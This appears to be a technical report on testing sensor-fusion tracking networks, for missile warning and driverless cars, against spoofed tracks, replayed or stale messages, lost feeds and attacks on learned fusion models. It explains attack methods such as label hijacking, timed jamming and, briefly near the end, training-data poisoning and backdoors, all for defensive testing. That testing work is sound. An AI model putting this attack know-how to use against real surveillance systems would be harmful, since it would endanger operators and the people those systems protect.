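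A delayed message does little harm if its timestamp is correct and the software applies it to the time it describes. If the software uses arrival time instead, the delay acts as a clock error, and reordered messages cause further errors. Suppose reports of 110 and 120 kilometres arrive in reverse order. The tracker predicts 110 and receives 120, which is outside the gate. It then predicts about 120 and receives 110, which is also outside. The two unmatched reports can start a false track that seems to fly backwards.

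Duplicate messages make a track seem more precise than it is. In the same example, one detection at 112 kilometres reduced the track's standard error from 2 kilometres to 0.9. If the software counts that detection twice, the error falls to 0.7 although no new evidence has arrived. The software that receives US warning messages already deletes second copies. Testers should try copies that differ in an unimportant field, to see whether the software still deletes them. They should also simulate two missiles launched close together, to see whether the software deletes one missile's report as a duplicate.

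A replayed message is genuine but old. If the software checks the message's age, the replay has no effect. If it doesn't, an object that has left reappears, or one that is still there seems to jump back to an earlier position.

*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) classifies attacks from a compromised node by what the node does in a single frame of data and by how the falsehood develops over time. In a single frame, the node may add, hide or move an object, or misreport its own position. Over time, the falsehood may stay in one place, wander at random or follow a planned path. Hallyburton and Pajic point out that ordinary tracking software filters out false objects that move implausibly, so a serious attacker has to supply a consistent path, and a tester should too.

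### Random errors and chosen ones

Random corruption is much easier to survive than data chosen by an attacker. Suppose a message gives a missile's range in metres as a 17-digit binary number, and a fault flips one digit at random. Flipping any of the ten smallest digits changes the range by at most 512 metres, less than the sensor's standard error of 1 kilometre. Flipping any of the four largest changes it by more than 8 kilometres, and the gate rejects the report if the original range was near the prediction. Only the three digits in between, worth about 1, 2 and 4 kilometres, produce an error that exceeds the sensor's standard error and still passes the gate. A random fault hits one of these three about one time in six, and the next fault may push the track the other way. An attacker can introduce an error of that size in every message, always in the same direction.

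Networks also use checksums, short codes computed from a message's contents that reveal most accidental changes. A checksum gives no protection if the fault occurs before the node computes it, because the code will then match the wrong contents. Testers therefore need to inject random errors both before and after the checksum is computed. Random errors can also produce a readable message, as happened when a faulty chip caused the American false warning of June 1980.

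Robustness to noise is a poor guide to robustness against an attacker. In consensus methods, neighbouring nodes repeatedly adjust their estimates towards each other. *Resilient Consensus-Based Target Tracking under False Data Injection Attacks in Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) says these methods cope better than distributed Kalman filters with noisy measurements and unstable links, but that deliberate false data remains a significant unsolved problem for them. Because each node moves its estimate towards those of its neighbours, false data from a compromised node also shifts the estimates of the nodes around it.

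### How a spoofed track can take over an identity

*Label Hijacking in Track Consensus-Based Distributed Multi-Target Tracking* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, March 2026) describes an attack that changes which label an object carries. It studies networks in which each sensor sees a limited area and runs its own tracker. The nodes exchange finished tracks, each with a label that identifies the object. When two tracks from different nodes are close enough, the network treats them as one object, fuses them and keeps the label of the track that has existed longer.

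The attack begins with a spoofed track that copies a real object closely enough for the network to match the two under one label. The real object then moves out of sight of every honest node, and the spoofed track, now the only one with that label, moves away. When the real object reappears, it is too far from the spoofed track to match, so the network gives it a new label. The spoofed track then moves close to a second object, which takes on the first object's original label. After that, the attacker can stop sending the spoofed track.

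In an air picture, a hostile drone could end up with an airliner's identity while the airliner appears as an unknown aircraft. Either error could lead an operator to make a bad decision. Radar would confirm both positions, as it would have for the unidentified jet from Rome to Tehran.

The attack depends on four assumptions:

1. The sensors' views are limited and overlap only in part, so an object can pass out of the honest nodes' sight.
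2. The attacker has compromised direct neighbours of the nodes it wants to deceive and of those whose tracks it wants to intercept.
3. The nodes do not know the network's geometry, so they cannot check whether a sender really observed the object it reports.
4. The attacker can tell when the real object enters and leaves the blind area. It infers this from the moment when nodes stop or resume reporting the object.

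Calatrava and colleagues simulated three sensors in a row, each with a range of 800 metres, and two moving objects. They compromised only the middle node and evaluated the tracking picture at the third. They made 100 runs of 80 time steps each. In one version of the attack, the spoofed track disappeared in the blind area and reappeared beside the second object, an impossible jump. In the other, it moved smoothly to the same place, within limits on speed and acceleration.

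Both versions transferred the identity in the run shown in detail, but the researchers give no success rate for all hundred runs. The abrupt jump worked because the matching step uses only distance and doesn't check whether an object could have moved that way. Averaged over the runs, the third node's count of objects was temporarily too low in the abrupt version and too high in the smooth one. In both versions, position error, measured by the OSPA distance, was clearly worse than without an attack, but the researchers plot it as curves and give no average figures.

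OSPA does not measure swapped identities, so the rise in it must come from missing, extra or misplaced tracks. A tester who relied on OSPA alone could notice the disturbance but miss the identity swap.

### A weakness in the matching rule

The matching step caps each distance between two tracks at a cut-off, averages the capped distances over time, and accepts the pair if the average is below the cut-off. Calatrava and colleagues note that two tracks therefore match if they are closer than the cut-off at even one moment.

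With a cut-off of 50 metres, any larger distance counts as 50 metres. Two tracks that are far apart in nine of ten time steps but 40 metres apart in the tenth have an average distance of (9 × 50 + 40)/10 = 49 metres, so the network classifies them as the same object.

Lowering the limit on the average distance to, say, 25 metres would reject the false match, but it would also reject some matches between honest nodes. This is because the rule counts any step in which only one node reports the object as 50 metres. If two honest nodes report positions 10 metres apart but both see the object in only four steps of ten, their average is (4 × 10 + 6 × 50)/10 = 34 metres, and a 25-metre limit would split one object into two. Averaging only over the steps in which both nodes report would keep this pair together and reject the false one. The spoofed track would then have to stay beside the second object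 for longer, which gives other checks more time to detect it. Testers could compare the two rules on the same recordings before anyone buys another sensor.

### Which assumption a defender can remove

Covering the blind areas would defeat the attack but would require more sensors. It is difficult to hide the pattern of reports from an attacker who controls a node, because neighbouring nodes send that node their tracks in normal operation.

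The second assumption is weaker than it looks. In this study, the attacker controls a compromised node's communication channel. If the sensor signs each track before sending it, the receiver can detect any track substituted in the channel. Signatures would therefore stop this form of the attack, but not an attacker who runs software on the node and can use its key.

The third assumption looks easiest to remove for fixed radars, because their owners already know where the radars are and roughly what terrain blocks their view. Sharing that information mostly requires software changes. Moving sensors would have to send updates, which would use bandwidth.

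The layout of the simulation shows the limits of this remedy, however. The two honest nodes are 1,800 metres apart and each has a range of 800 metres, which leaves a gap of at least 200 metres between them. The compromised node stands at one edge of the gap, close enough to see into it, so its report of an object there would pass a check on whether it could have seen the object.

A more useful check is whether another node should have seen the object. A spoofed track that crosses the third node's view before it meets the second object will be missing from that node's detections. The attacker could avoid this by having the track meet the object near the edge of the gap or jump straight to it, but a motion check would catch the jump. Coverage information makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. It also shows when an object's identity depends on a single node, so the software can lower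 its confidence in the label until there is new evidence of identity.

### Authentication and provenance

Message authentication attaches a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The code lets the receiver detect messages that were changed in transit or sent by outsiders. An old message still has a valid code, so authentication stops replay only if the code also covers a time or serial number that the receiver checks. Testers should therefore replay old messages with valid codes as well as send forged ones.

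False messages from a compromised node can still pass authentication. Hallyburton and Pajic assume such an attacker, an insider with valid keys, and regard cryptography as necessary but insufficient against it.

Provenance records list the nodes and messages that contributed to each track, which helps repair the damage after a compromise. If investigators find that a node was compromised, they can remove its data and recompute the picture. The records also show when two apparently independent tracks came from the same measurement, which causes double counting. They take up storage and bandwidth, and a compromised node can falsify its own entries, for instance by presenting a relayed track as its own observation. Testers can identify a node as compromised halfway through a run and measure how long the system takes to produce a picture without its data.

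### Checking reports against coverage

Hallyburton and Pajic's system, MATE, defends against compromised nodes by comparing what each node reports with what it should be able to see. It receives each node's tracks and an estimate of the area the node can currently see. If a node reports an object that trusted nodes should also see but don't, MATE lowers its trust in both the object and the node. It does not penalise a node for failing to report objects outside its view.

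MATE keeps two running totals for each node, α for evidence that supports it and β for evidence against it. Expected trust is α/(α + β), so a node with α = 8 and β = 2 has a trust of 0.8. Hallyburton and Pajic let negative evidence count for more, so nodes lose trust faster than they gain it. If each contradiction counts three times, two contradictions raise β from 2 to 8 and cut trust to 0.5. The system then reduces the node's influence on the Kalman filter in proportion. In the missile example, the detection at 112 kilometres would move the track to 110.8 kilometres instead of 111.6.

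The tests of MATE took place at simulated road junctions, each with four nodes that used lidar, a laser-based sensor. When one node reported stationary phantom objects, MATE removed 94 per cent of the tracking error that the attack added. When two of the four reported wandering phantoms, it removed an average of 76 per cent. When one node hid two real objects, the fused picture barely changed because other nodes detected them, but MATE still identified the node as untrustworthy.

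The second result is less reassuring than it sounds because, although half the nodes were compromised, their randomly wandering phantoms were unlikely to coincide, so the two nodes probably gave each other little support. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that coordinated attackers reporting the same phantom would be harder to catch. They also did not test a node that falsifies its coverage, for example by reporting a blocked view to hide an object. Where views hardly overlap, the method has almost nothing to compare, which is a more serious problem for long-range warning sensors than for four overlapping sensors at a junction.

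The attacks also began two seconds into each run, so no node had built up a long honest record. A node with totals of 800 and 200 has the same trust of 0.8, but the same two contradictions would lower it only to 0.795. MATE limits this effect by gradually discounting old evidence. Testers can examine how quickly it should do so by leaving a node honest for a long stretch of recorded data and corrupting it only when the simulated attack begins.

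Once a system has identified a bad node, it still has to replace the lost information. *Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking via BAG-Aware Mutual Information Maximization* (Adhikari, Chaulagain and Subbarao, 2026) describes a method that excludes the suspect data and steers the unaffected sensors towards the target's location as estimated from the remaining data. In simulations, this kept tracking robust after an attack. A network of fixed radars cannot reposition its sensors in this way.

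### Rules that tolerate a limited number of liars

Other defences combine the reports so that a limited number of false ones cannot distort the result much, without trying to identify the compromised nodes. Researchers call nodes that deliberately alter their reports Byzantine.

Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, build on a rule that Keith Marzullo published in 1990. Each of n sensors reports an interval that should contain the true value. The designer chooses f, the largest number of sensors that might be wrong. The rule finds every point that lies in at least n − f intervals and returns the range from the lowest such point to the highest. If no more than f sensors are wrong, this range always contains the true value.

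The maximum width of the result depends on f. If f is less than n/3, rounded up, the result is no wider than the interval of at least one correct sensor. If f is at least that large but less than n/2, rounded up, the result is no wider than the widest reported interval, which may be false. For larger f, the result can be arbitrarily wide. With five sensors, f = 1 gives the stronger guarantee, f = 2 gives the weaker one and f = 3 gives none.

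Suppose five radars measure the range to a missile 110 kilometres away, each to within 2 kilometres. Their uncorrupted readings are 108.5, 109, 110, 110.5 and 111. Each reading represents an interval extending 2 kilometres either side of it, so 109 represents 107 to 111. In the second row of the table, the radar that read 110.5 falsely reports 113.5. In the third row, the radar that read 108.5 falsely reports 113.5.

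| Lying radars | Result with f = 1 (km) | Result with f = 2 (km) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 108.5 to 111 | 108 to 112 |
| One | 109 to 110.5 | 108 to 112 |
| Two | 111.5 to 112 | 109 to 113 |

With one compromised radar, the estimates from both settings contain the true range. With two compromised radars and f = 1, the estimate misses the true range by at least 1.5 kilometres and is also the narrowest in the table, so an operator would see an unusually precise estimate just when the rule had failed. Setting f = 2 keeps the true range inside the estimate, but makes the estimate 4 kilometres wide even when no radar is compromised. Testers should therefore include one more compromised radar than the system is designed to tolerate, and check whether the system gives any sign that something is wrong.

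A compromised sensor can do harm even when the number of compromised sensors is within the limit. With f = 1, one compromised radar that has seen the other four readings can report 109.5. The resulting interval then runs from 108 to 111, twice as wide as with the cruder false reading. The 109.5 reading is within half a kilometre of the truth, so no accuracy check would flag it. Ivanov and colleagues found that an attacker gains from sending last, and they recommend that the most precise sensors transmit first. They also advise designers to protect those sensors first, since compromising them does the most damage.

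The attacker's knowledge therefore matters as much as the number of nodes it controls. Ivanov and colleagues assume that the attacker sees every message on the network. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes the usual Byzantine node as one that knows its own observations but not other sensors'. A test result needs to come with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker is assumed to know, control and want, because a rule may work well against an attacker that knows only its own observations and poorly against one that sees every message.

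In simulations with ten sensors, *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) found that Marzullo's rule and a related one performed well as long as no more than a third of the sensors were faulty, which supports the bound of one third. It also compared the accuracy of the fused estimates with how closely two separate users of the data agreed. Among the simpler averaging rules, the one that put most weight on agreement had the largest errors. Two command centres with matching pictures may therefore both be wrong, so testers should compare each picture with the truth as well as with the other.

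In a warning network, n is the number of sensors that can see a given object. A network of fifty radars may have only two that can see a particular missile, and if one of them sends false reports, the other cannot outvote it. The strong guarantee requires four sensors to tolerate one that sends false reports.

### What the Pentagon's cyber test manual requires

The Department of War's manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), in force since 25 February 2026, sets rules for cyber tests during the development of all US military systems. Because these systems range from ships to cloud services, a team testing a fusion network has to work out how the manual's requirements apply to nodes, messages and tracks.

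Testers have to use realistic data flows and include disrupted and low-bandwidth conditions. For connections between systems, the manual lists checks on authentication, encryption and man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone intercepts and may alter messages between two parties. For embedded devices and networks that do not use internet protocols, it also lists validation of incoming data. Testers also have to examine trust relationships with outside systems. In a fusion network, those systems would include a partner's radar whose tracks the software accepts without checking them.

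Before an attack begins, the team has to record how the system normally performs. This may include searching for intruders already in the network. The search is especially important for trust-based defences, because if a node is already compromised when the baseline is recorded, its false data would look normal.

The manual forbids test teams from using a component's known weakness as a reason to leave it out of a test. It also tells them to assess attacks that exploit several weaknesses at once. If a fusion network tolerates one node sending false data, teams should therefore test it with two, even if its developers object that it was not designed to withstand that.

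The Department of War also wants to know whether the system and its defenders can prevent, detect, contain and recover from an attack within the time the mission allows, which could be minutes for missile warning. A system that identifies a compromised node after half an hour might score well on detection but still be too late for the commander who received the node's tracks. If an attack could endanger a live system, the team has to run it on a cyber range, an isolated copy of the network built for testing.

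These tests do not replace operational testing by the system's real users, but the manual calls for representative operators and defenders where feasible. Test reports must record the tested configuration and data flows, and any departures from the plan. For a fusion network, that record should include the value of f, the matching cut-off and the coverage maps in use, since changing any of them can change which attacks succeed.

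## Testing with missing, late and degraded feeds

A feed can fail without carrying any false messages. When a satellite link drops out, a radar stops for repairs or jamming masks radar echoes, the fusion system has to keep estimating the positions of the objects it tracks. Testers reproduce these failures by deleting, delaying or thinning out entries in a recorded log.

### What happens to a track without data

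A track without detections coasts, and its uncertainty grows mainly because a small error in velocity adds up to a large error in position. If the position error is σₚ and the velocity error is σᵥ, the position error after t seconds is

σ(t) = √(σₚ² + σᵥ² t²)

provided the two errors are independent and the object does not manoeuvre. With errors of 50 metres and 10 metres a second, 30 seconds without data give √(50² + 300²), or about 304 metres. That is six times the original error. In two dimensions the gate's area grows with the square of the error, so it becomes 37 times larger.

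The table continues the example. Its last column gives the chance that at least one false detection falls inside the gate, assuming one false detection per ten square kilometres in each scan.

| Seconds without data | Position error (m) | Gate area (km²) | Growth in area | Chance of a false detection in the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 112 | 0.4 | 5 | 4% |
| 30 | 304 | 2.7 | 37 | 23% |
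| 60 | 602 | 10.5 | 145 | 65% |
| 120 | 1,201 | 41.7 | 577 | 98% |

These figures leave out the sensor's own error, which makes the gate larger at the start and its proportional growth smaller. With a sensor error of 50 metres, the gate grows 19-fold in 30 seconds instead of 37-fold. Manoeuvres increase the growth. If the object's acceleration is uncertain by 1 metre per second squared, about a tenth of gravity, the position error after 30 seconds is 543 metres.

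A tracker must eventually delete tracks that stop receiving data. The tracker in *Integrated Gaussian Processes for Robust and Adaptive Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) deletes a track if the object has clearly left the field of view, if its position has become too uncertain, or if too many steps in a row have brought no detection. When several tracks lose their data at the same time, a limit on missed steps deletes them all at once, while a limit on uncertainty deletes the least certain ones first. With an uncertainty limit of 500 metres, the track in the example would last about 50 seconds, but a track with twice the velocity error would last only 25. New tracks usually have the least certain velocities, so in an attack the system might lose the most recently launched missiles first.

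Gammelli and colleagues advise designers to tune the coasting limit to the scene. *Edge-Aware Thermal Infrared UAV Swarm Tracking* (2026), which follows drones in infrared video, got its best score by coasting for a single frame. That may suit video, where drones often reappear almost at once, but a warning system with the same setting would drop all its tracks in a brief outage. When the data returned, each object would have to qualify as a new track. Under a rule of three detections in five scans, with a scan every five seconds, that takes at least ten seconds from the first detection, and the object may get a different track number.

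### A lost feed and a spoofed detection together

Suppose the sensor in the example has an error of 50 metres and scans every five seconds. At the next scan, the gate extends 263 metres from the predicted position. A spoofed detection 600 metres away falls outside the gate, so it may start a false track but doesn't affect the real one.

If the feed stops for 30 seconds without any spoofing, the gate grows to 935 metres. The first real detection after the outage very probably falls inside it, and the track recovers.

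If both faults occur, the spoofed detection arrives through another feed at the end of the outage and is the only detection in the gate. The tracker gives its prediction so little weight that it moves the track 97 per cent of the way to the spoofed detection, or 584 metres. It also changes the velocity by 19 metres a second and reports a position error of only 49 metres. When the real feed returns five seconds later, the true detection is 679 metres from the new prediction, and the gate has shrunk to 232 metres. The tracker rejects the real object and may start a second track for it. If it does, the operator sees two objects, and the false one has the original identity.

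Testing either fault alone would have shown no lasting problem with the real track. Testers therefore need four runs on the same recording: one clean, one with the outage, one with the spoofed detection and one with both.

### Silent, empty and stale feeds

A radar that sends no detections may have scanned and found nothing, or it may have stopped working. An empty scan from a working radar is evidence that the object is outside the sensor's field of view or does not exist. LeGrand and Ferrari (2020) call this negative information in *The Role of Bounded Fields-of-View and Negative Information in Finite Set Statistics*. In simulations for *Framework for Network-Constrained Tracking of Cyclists and Pedestrians* (2022), even a few such reports helped the tracker significantly, because it could discard tracks that sensors should have confirmed but didn't.

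The same reasoning gives the wrong result if the feed is dead. Suppose a tracker is 95 per cent sure that an object exists, and a working radar detects a real object in 70 per cent of scans. Each empty scan multiplies the odds that the object exists by 0.3, the chance of missing it. The odds start at 19 to 1, so five empty scans reduce the probability to 4 per cent. If the radar was switched off, those scans provided no evidence, and the probability should have stayed near 95 per cent.

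A better radar makes the mistake worse. If it normally detects the object in 90 per cent of scans, two scans with no data cut the probability to 16 per cent. The error can also move a track. *Split Happens!* (2022) describes filters that respond to an empty scan by shifting the estimated position out of the sensor's view, so a failed radar could push a real object's track towards areas the radar doesn't cover.

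*Resource-Constrained Adaptive Search and Tracking for Sparse Dynamic Targets* (2014) correctly handles places the sensor cannot observe, such as a blind spot in a radar beam, by having the tracker carry its predicted probability forward unchanged. But the method assumes that the system knows which places are observable, and after an unexpected failure it no longer does.

The software can also make the opposite mistake and treat every empty scan as an outage. It will then coast a spoofed track that a working radar doesn't detect, when it should count the missed detection as evidence against the track.

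A stale feed repeats old data as if they were current. If a radar keeps sending the last position of a ship moving at 5 metres a second, the repeated position is only 25 metres behind the prediction after one five-second scan, so it falls inside the tracker's gate. As the repeats continue, the tracker's estimate of the ship's speed falls towards zero and its estimated uncertainty shrinks. An airliner moves 1,250 metres in the same five seconds, so the repeated position falls outside its gate. The tracker then extends the real track by prediction alone and may start a stationary one near the old position.

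Service messages can help testers distinguish between a radar that detects nothing, a silent feed and stale data. In ASTERIX, a European format for surveillance data, *Asterix category 002* defines messages that give the time when a radar's antenna crossed north or entered a sector. If such a message arrives without detections, the radar probably scanned and detected nothing. If the messages stop, the feed is silent. If messages still arrive but the crossing time stops advancing, the data are stale. EUROCONTROL (2025), the European air traffic organisation, also specifies separate reports on the status of ground systems. Testers should disrupt the status reports and the detections separately, because a system may keep reporting normal operation while its detections are frozen.

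None of this catches old data with new timestamps. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tested that fault on learned models that combine cameras with lidar. They scored detection by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a model for locating objects correctly without reporting ones that aren't there. When the lidar data were one frame old, about a tenth of a second, one model's score fell from 84.1 to 9.7 for cars and from 87.6 to 34.2 for pedestrians. A newer model, BEVFusion, fell from 88.8 to 30.5 for cars on a different set of recordings.

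In one pictured example, the delayed model still found many of the objects but placed them closer to where they had been. That makes stale data harder to notice than missing data, because the display still shows objects. Delaying the camera by one frame barely affected the older detector, but a three-frame camera delay cut the accuracy of a separate tracking model by 73 per cent. A tester who delays only one sensor, or scores only detection, could easily miss this sensitivity to delay.

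### Random, correlated and timed losses

The simplest dropout test deletes each scan with a fixed probability. But real outages tend to come in blocks, because a cut link or a jammer affects many scans in a row. Engineers often represent these outages with the Gilbert–Elliott model, in which a link switches between a good state and a bad one with fixed probabilities.

Suppose two links each lose 10 per cent of scans, with a scan every five seconds. On the first link, losses are independent, so the chance of losing six particular scans in a row is one in a million. On the second, outages last a minute on average, and the chance is about 6.5 per cent. Both links have 90 per cent availability, but a 30-second gap is about 65,000 times more likely on the second.

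*Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels* (2014) describes an earlier theoretical result that when measurements are lost at random, a filter's expected error can grow without limit if the arrival rate is below a critical value. This threshold matters for processes whose errors multiply at every step. In the constant-velocity example, the error grows only in proportion to time, so the average error stays finite at any arrival rate above zero. But a finite average doesn't guarantee that the filter will keep a missile track through the particular gap that occurs during its flight.

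Losses can also be correlated across feeds. If two feeds each fail 10 per cent of the time independently, both are missing 1 per cent of the time. If they fail only when a shared relay fails, both are missing 10 per cent of the time, and the system cannot use one to confirm the other during those outages.

An opponent can choose when to block a feed. *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Energy Management over an SINR-Based Network* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who can interfere with a limited number of transmissions and wants the largest possible error at a known final time. The attacker's best choice is to interfere with consecutive transmissions at the end. In the earlier example, if the system must estimate a position after 24 scans and an opponent blocks the last six, the position error is 304 metres. With the same 25 per cent loss rate, the error is no more than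 about 71 metres if the blocked scans are spread out so that at most the last one is missing when the estimate is made.

There are 134,596 ways to choose six scans out of 24, so a test that deletes six at random would hit the worst pattern about once in 135,000 runs. A tester can instead delete every possible block of six consecutive scans, which takes 19 runs. The theory assumes that the attacker knows when the estimate matters. This is realistic for missile warning, because an opponent who launches the missiles knows the timetable fairly well.

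### How operators rate coverage

Warning operators already have rules for describing partial losses, set out in a 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes quotes. For strategic warning, the manager of the infrared, radar or nuclear-detonation sensors rates how much of a defined threat area they cover. Less than 25 per cent is red, 25 to 74.9 per cent is yellow, and 75 per cent or more is green.

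A sensor type can be rated green even with a gap as large as a quarter of the threat area. If infrared and radar are both green with 75 per cent coverage and their gaps do not overlap, only half the area has both kinds of sensor. The rating also doesn't show where the gaps are, which an opponent would care about. A test that removes coverage at random will rarely put the missile in a gap, so testers should put it there deliberately.

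Theatre warning has a stricter rule for its satellites and counts as green only when two of them can see the whole area of interest. Each part of the theatre system rates its sensors, processors and communications separately and reports the worst of the three ratings. If a change in status lasts more than two minutes, or staff expect it to, they must immediately report the outage, its cause and the estimated recovery time.

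Two minutes is long compared with the growth of uncertainty. The track in the table reaches an error of 1.2 kilometres in that time, and an intercontinental missile near the end of powered flight covers about 840 kilometres. The rule also asks staff to predict how long an outage will last, which they may not know if an opponent caused it. These rules translate into test conditions fairly directly:

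| Condition in the test | What the tester checks |
|---|---|
| Coverage just above 75 per cent, with the missile in the gap | Whether operators can see where the gap is, or only a green rating |
| One of two satellites removed over part of a theatre | Whether the rating leaves green and the reported position error grows |
| Sensor, processor and communications broken one at a time | Whether the overall rating follows the broken part |
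| Single outages of 110 and 130 seconds, with no hint of their length | Whether staff report the longer one promptly |
| Repeated outages of 110 seconds with short recoveries | Whether anyone reports a feed that is missing most of the time |
| Fast message path cut, slower path intact | Whether the software accepts the later copies or deletes them as old or duplicate |

The last condition is likely in an attack because the slower path is more likely to survive. Under the instruction, warning may become less timely as the system suffers damage. Late data are less useful even when the software handles them perfectly. If every detection arrives 20 seconds late, the tracker has to predict 20 seconds ahead to show the target's current position, and the error in the example rises from 50 to 206 metres. A tester should check that the displayed uncertainty accounts for this delay.

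A participant in a theatre warning conference may also fail to answer a poll. The operator then says "Nothing Heard", moves on to the others, and normally passes the report over another line. The phrase records that the participant has not acknowledged the warning, and fusion software likewise needs to record when a feed has not responded. A full test should also cover the failure of both main processing sites, after which the remaining staff have to use preset release rules and voice reports.

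### Removing a sensor from a learned model

A Kalman filter has an explicit rule for missing data, but a neural network that always received data from two sensors in training may not have learned one. Researchers on driverless cars have measured the effect of removing one sensor. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) and *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used the same collection of recordings from Boston and Singapore. The table gives the mean average precision (mAP) of some of their models.

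| Model and study | Trained with sensors missing | Both sensors | Lidar removed | Camera removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (Essl and colleagues) | No | 66.9 | 1.1 | 56.4 |
| SB-BEVFusion (Essl and colleagues) | Yes | 67.4 | 20.0 | 64.5 |
| SparseFusion (Park, Kim and colleagues) | No | 71.0 | 0.0 | 59.7 |
| CMT (Park, Kim and colleagues) | Yes | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| MoME (Park, Kim and colleagues) | Yes | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 |

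Without lidar, the models trained only on data from both sensors were useless, even though their cameras still worked. A detector built for cameras alone scored 34.9 in the same comparison, so the images contained plenty of information that the fusion models could not use. The better models trained with missing sensors scored above 34.9, and they were no less accurate when both sensors worked.

Training may not explain the whole difference, because the designs also differ. SB-BEVFusion changes how the network merges data from the two sensors. MoME has separate decoders for camera, lidar and both together, and a router sends each query, which represents a possible object, to one of them. The researchers trained the router by dropping the camera a third of the time, the lidar another third and neither the rest of the time. When they removed the lidar in testing, the router sent 92 per cent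 of queries to the camera decoder.

Fusion systems differ in which sensor they depend on most. *MambaFusion* (2026), trained with a 15 per cent dropout rate, kept 85 per cent of its mean average precision without cameras and 67 per cent without lidar. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five designs and found that degraded camera images did far more harm than degraded radar data, because the designs relied mainly on the camera. Testers of a warning system therefore need to remove each feed in turn, including those its designers consider secondary.

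A test report should give absolute accuracy scores alongside the percentage of accuracy retained under sensor failure, because that percentage can be high when accuracy on clean data is poor. In one version of MoME, Park, Kim and colleagues left out the router and took the answer of whichever decoder was most confident. The decoders' confidence scores were not comparable, so accuracy on clean data fell from 70.3 to 33.4. Average accuracy under sensor failure was about 38, which was 113 per cent of the clean score but well below the ordinary model's average of 55 under failure.

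### Intermittent and partial failures

Removing one sensor for a whole test is still a mild condition, since the other always works. Li, Ma and Li (2026), in *ModalPatch*, dropped camera and lidar frames independently, so at a drop rate of 50 per cent both were missing in a quarter of frames. CMT's score fell from 70.1 with complete data to 60.5, 42.9 and 27.2 at drop rates of 10, 30 and 50 per cent. Its dropout training had not prepared it for frames with no data from either sensor.

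Three of the four models in that experiment received zeros in place of missing data, which makes a sensor that has stopped sending data look like one that has detected nothing. The fourth, UniBEV, has a built-in way to handle missing inputs. It scored lowest on complete data, at 64.2, but highest at a 50 per cent drop rate, at 35.5 against 27 to 28 for the others. The models differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the argument for marking missing data explicitly.

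ModalPatch predicts a missing sensor's features from the previous six frames. At a 50 per cent drop rate, it raised CMT's score from 27.2 to 44.2 but BEVFusion's by less than 4 points. This is a form of coasting inside a neural network and has similar risks. If an outage continues, the module predicts from its own earlier predictions, and errors can accumulate. It also cannot predict an object that first appeared during the outage. The essential test for missile warning is therefore to introduce a new missile while the feeds are down and check that the system doesn't present a picture based on old data as current.

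*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that fusing corrupted data can give a worse result than using one good sensor alone, so a damaged sensor can do more harm than a missing one. The paper's method estimates how reliable the camera is and reduces its weight accordingly. Under sensor failure, this method lost 1.2 points of accuracy, while a strong existing model lost about 5.

Training can also cover missing and degraded feeds. *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation* (2026), which concerns aiming radio beams, describes training on a mixture of clean data, one degraded sensor, one missing sensor, and one degraded with another missing. Plain dropout wastes data, and *On Modality Incomplete Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (2025) calculates that a 60 per cent dropout rate can exclude up to 30 per cent of images from training. It proposes splitting each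 pair of images into two separate examples instead. Testers should hold back some kinds of failure from training, since a model may handle only the faults it was trained on. MoME, trained only on complete sensor losses, still did reasonably well when its lidar could see just a 120-degree sector, scoring 50.6 compared with 22.0 for a version of BEVFusion.

The evidence closest to military surveillance is less encouraging. Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection*, studied systems that detect drones with combinations of cameras, infrared, sound and radio. In the existing models, a degraded sensor kept its full influence on the result. The researchers added an uncertainty estimate for each sensor and a rule that switched off uncertain ones, but the rule preserved accuracy only when it rarely switched any off. Weighting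 the sensors by the strength of their evidence did no better than simple averaging. Their uncertainty-based detector also drew more false boxes on infrared frames that contained no drone. A test of feed quality therefore has to include long stretches without a target.

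## Attacks on learned fusion models

A neural network that fuses sensor data learns from examples how much weight to give each sensor, and an attacker who understands that weighting can exploit it.

An opponent can alter what the sensors measure while the system is in use, which is called evasion, or corrupt the examples from which the network learns, which is called poisoning. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that leaves the network accurate until a chosen trigger appears. *SoK*, a survey of 48 studies of attacks on driverless cars (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), mentions a lane detector with a backdoor triggered by traffic cones.

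An ordinary accuracy test will miss a backdoor unless the test data happen to contain the trigger. Testers can plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model and check whether their acceptance tests detect it. An opponent may be able to poison the training data without a break-in. If developers train a warning system on recordings of an opponent's launches and exercises, the opponent has some control over the training data.

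### Early and late fusion

Early fusion combines the sensors' raw data, late fusion combines the outputs of separate detectors, and many current models combine intermediate features.

An invented example shows how an attack on one sensor affects late fusion. A camera detector and a radar detector each give a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of an object, c and r, and the system combines them as

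s = w c + (1 − w) r

where w is the camera's weight. It reports an object if s is at least 0.45. Both detectors normally give a real object 0.9 and empty space 0.1. If w is 0.8, an attack that cuts the camera's score to 0.1 lowers the total to 0.26 and hides the object, while the same attack on the radar leaves a total of 0.74. With equal weights, either attack leaves 0.5, so the system still reports the object.

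With equal weights, however, an attacker who raises one detector's score for empty space from 0.1 to 0.9 also produces a weighted total of 0.5, and the system reports an object that doesn't exist. Raising the threshold to 0.55 stops this but lets an attack on either sensor hide a real object. Testers therefore need to count hidden objects and false objects separately.

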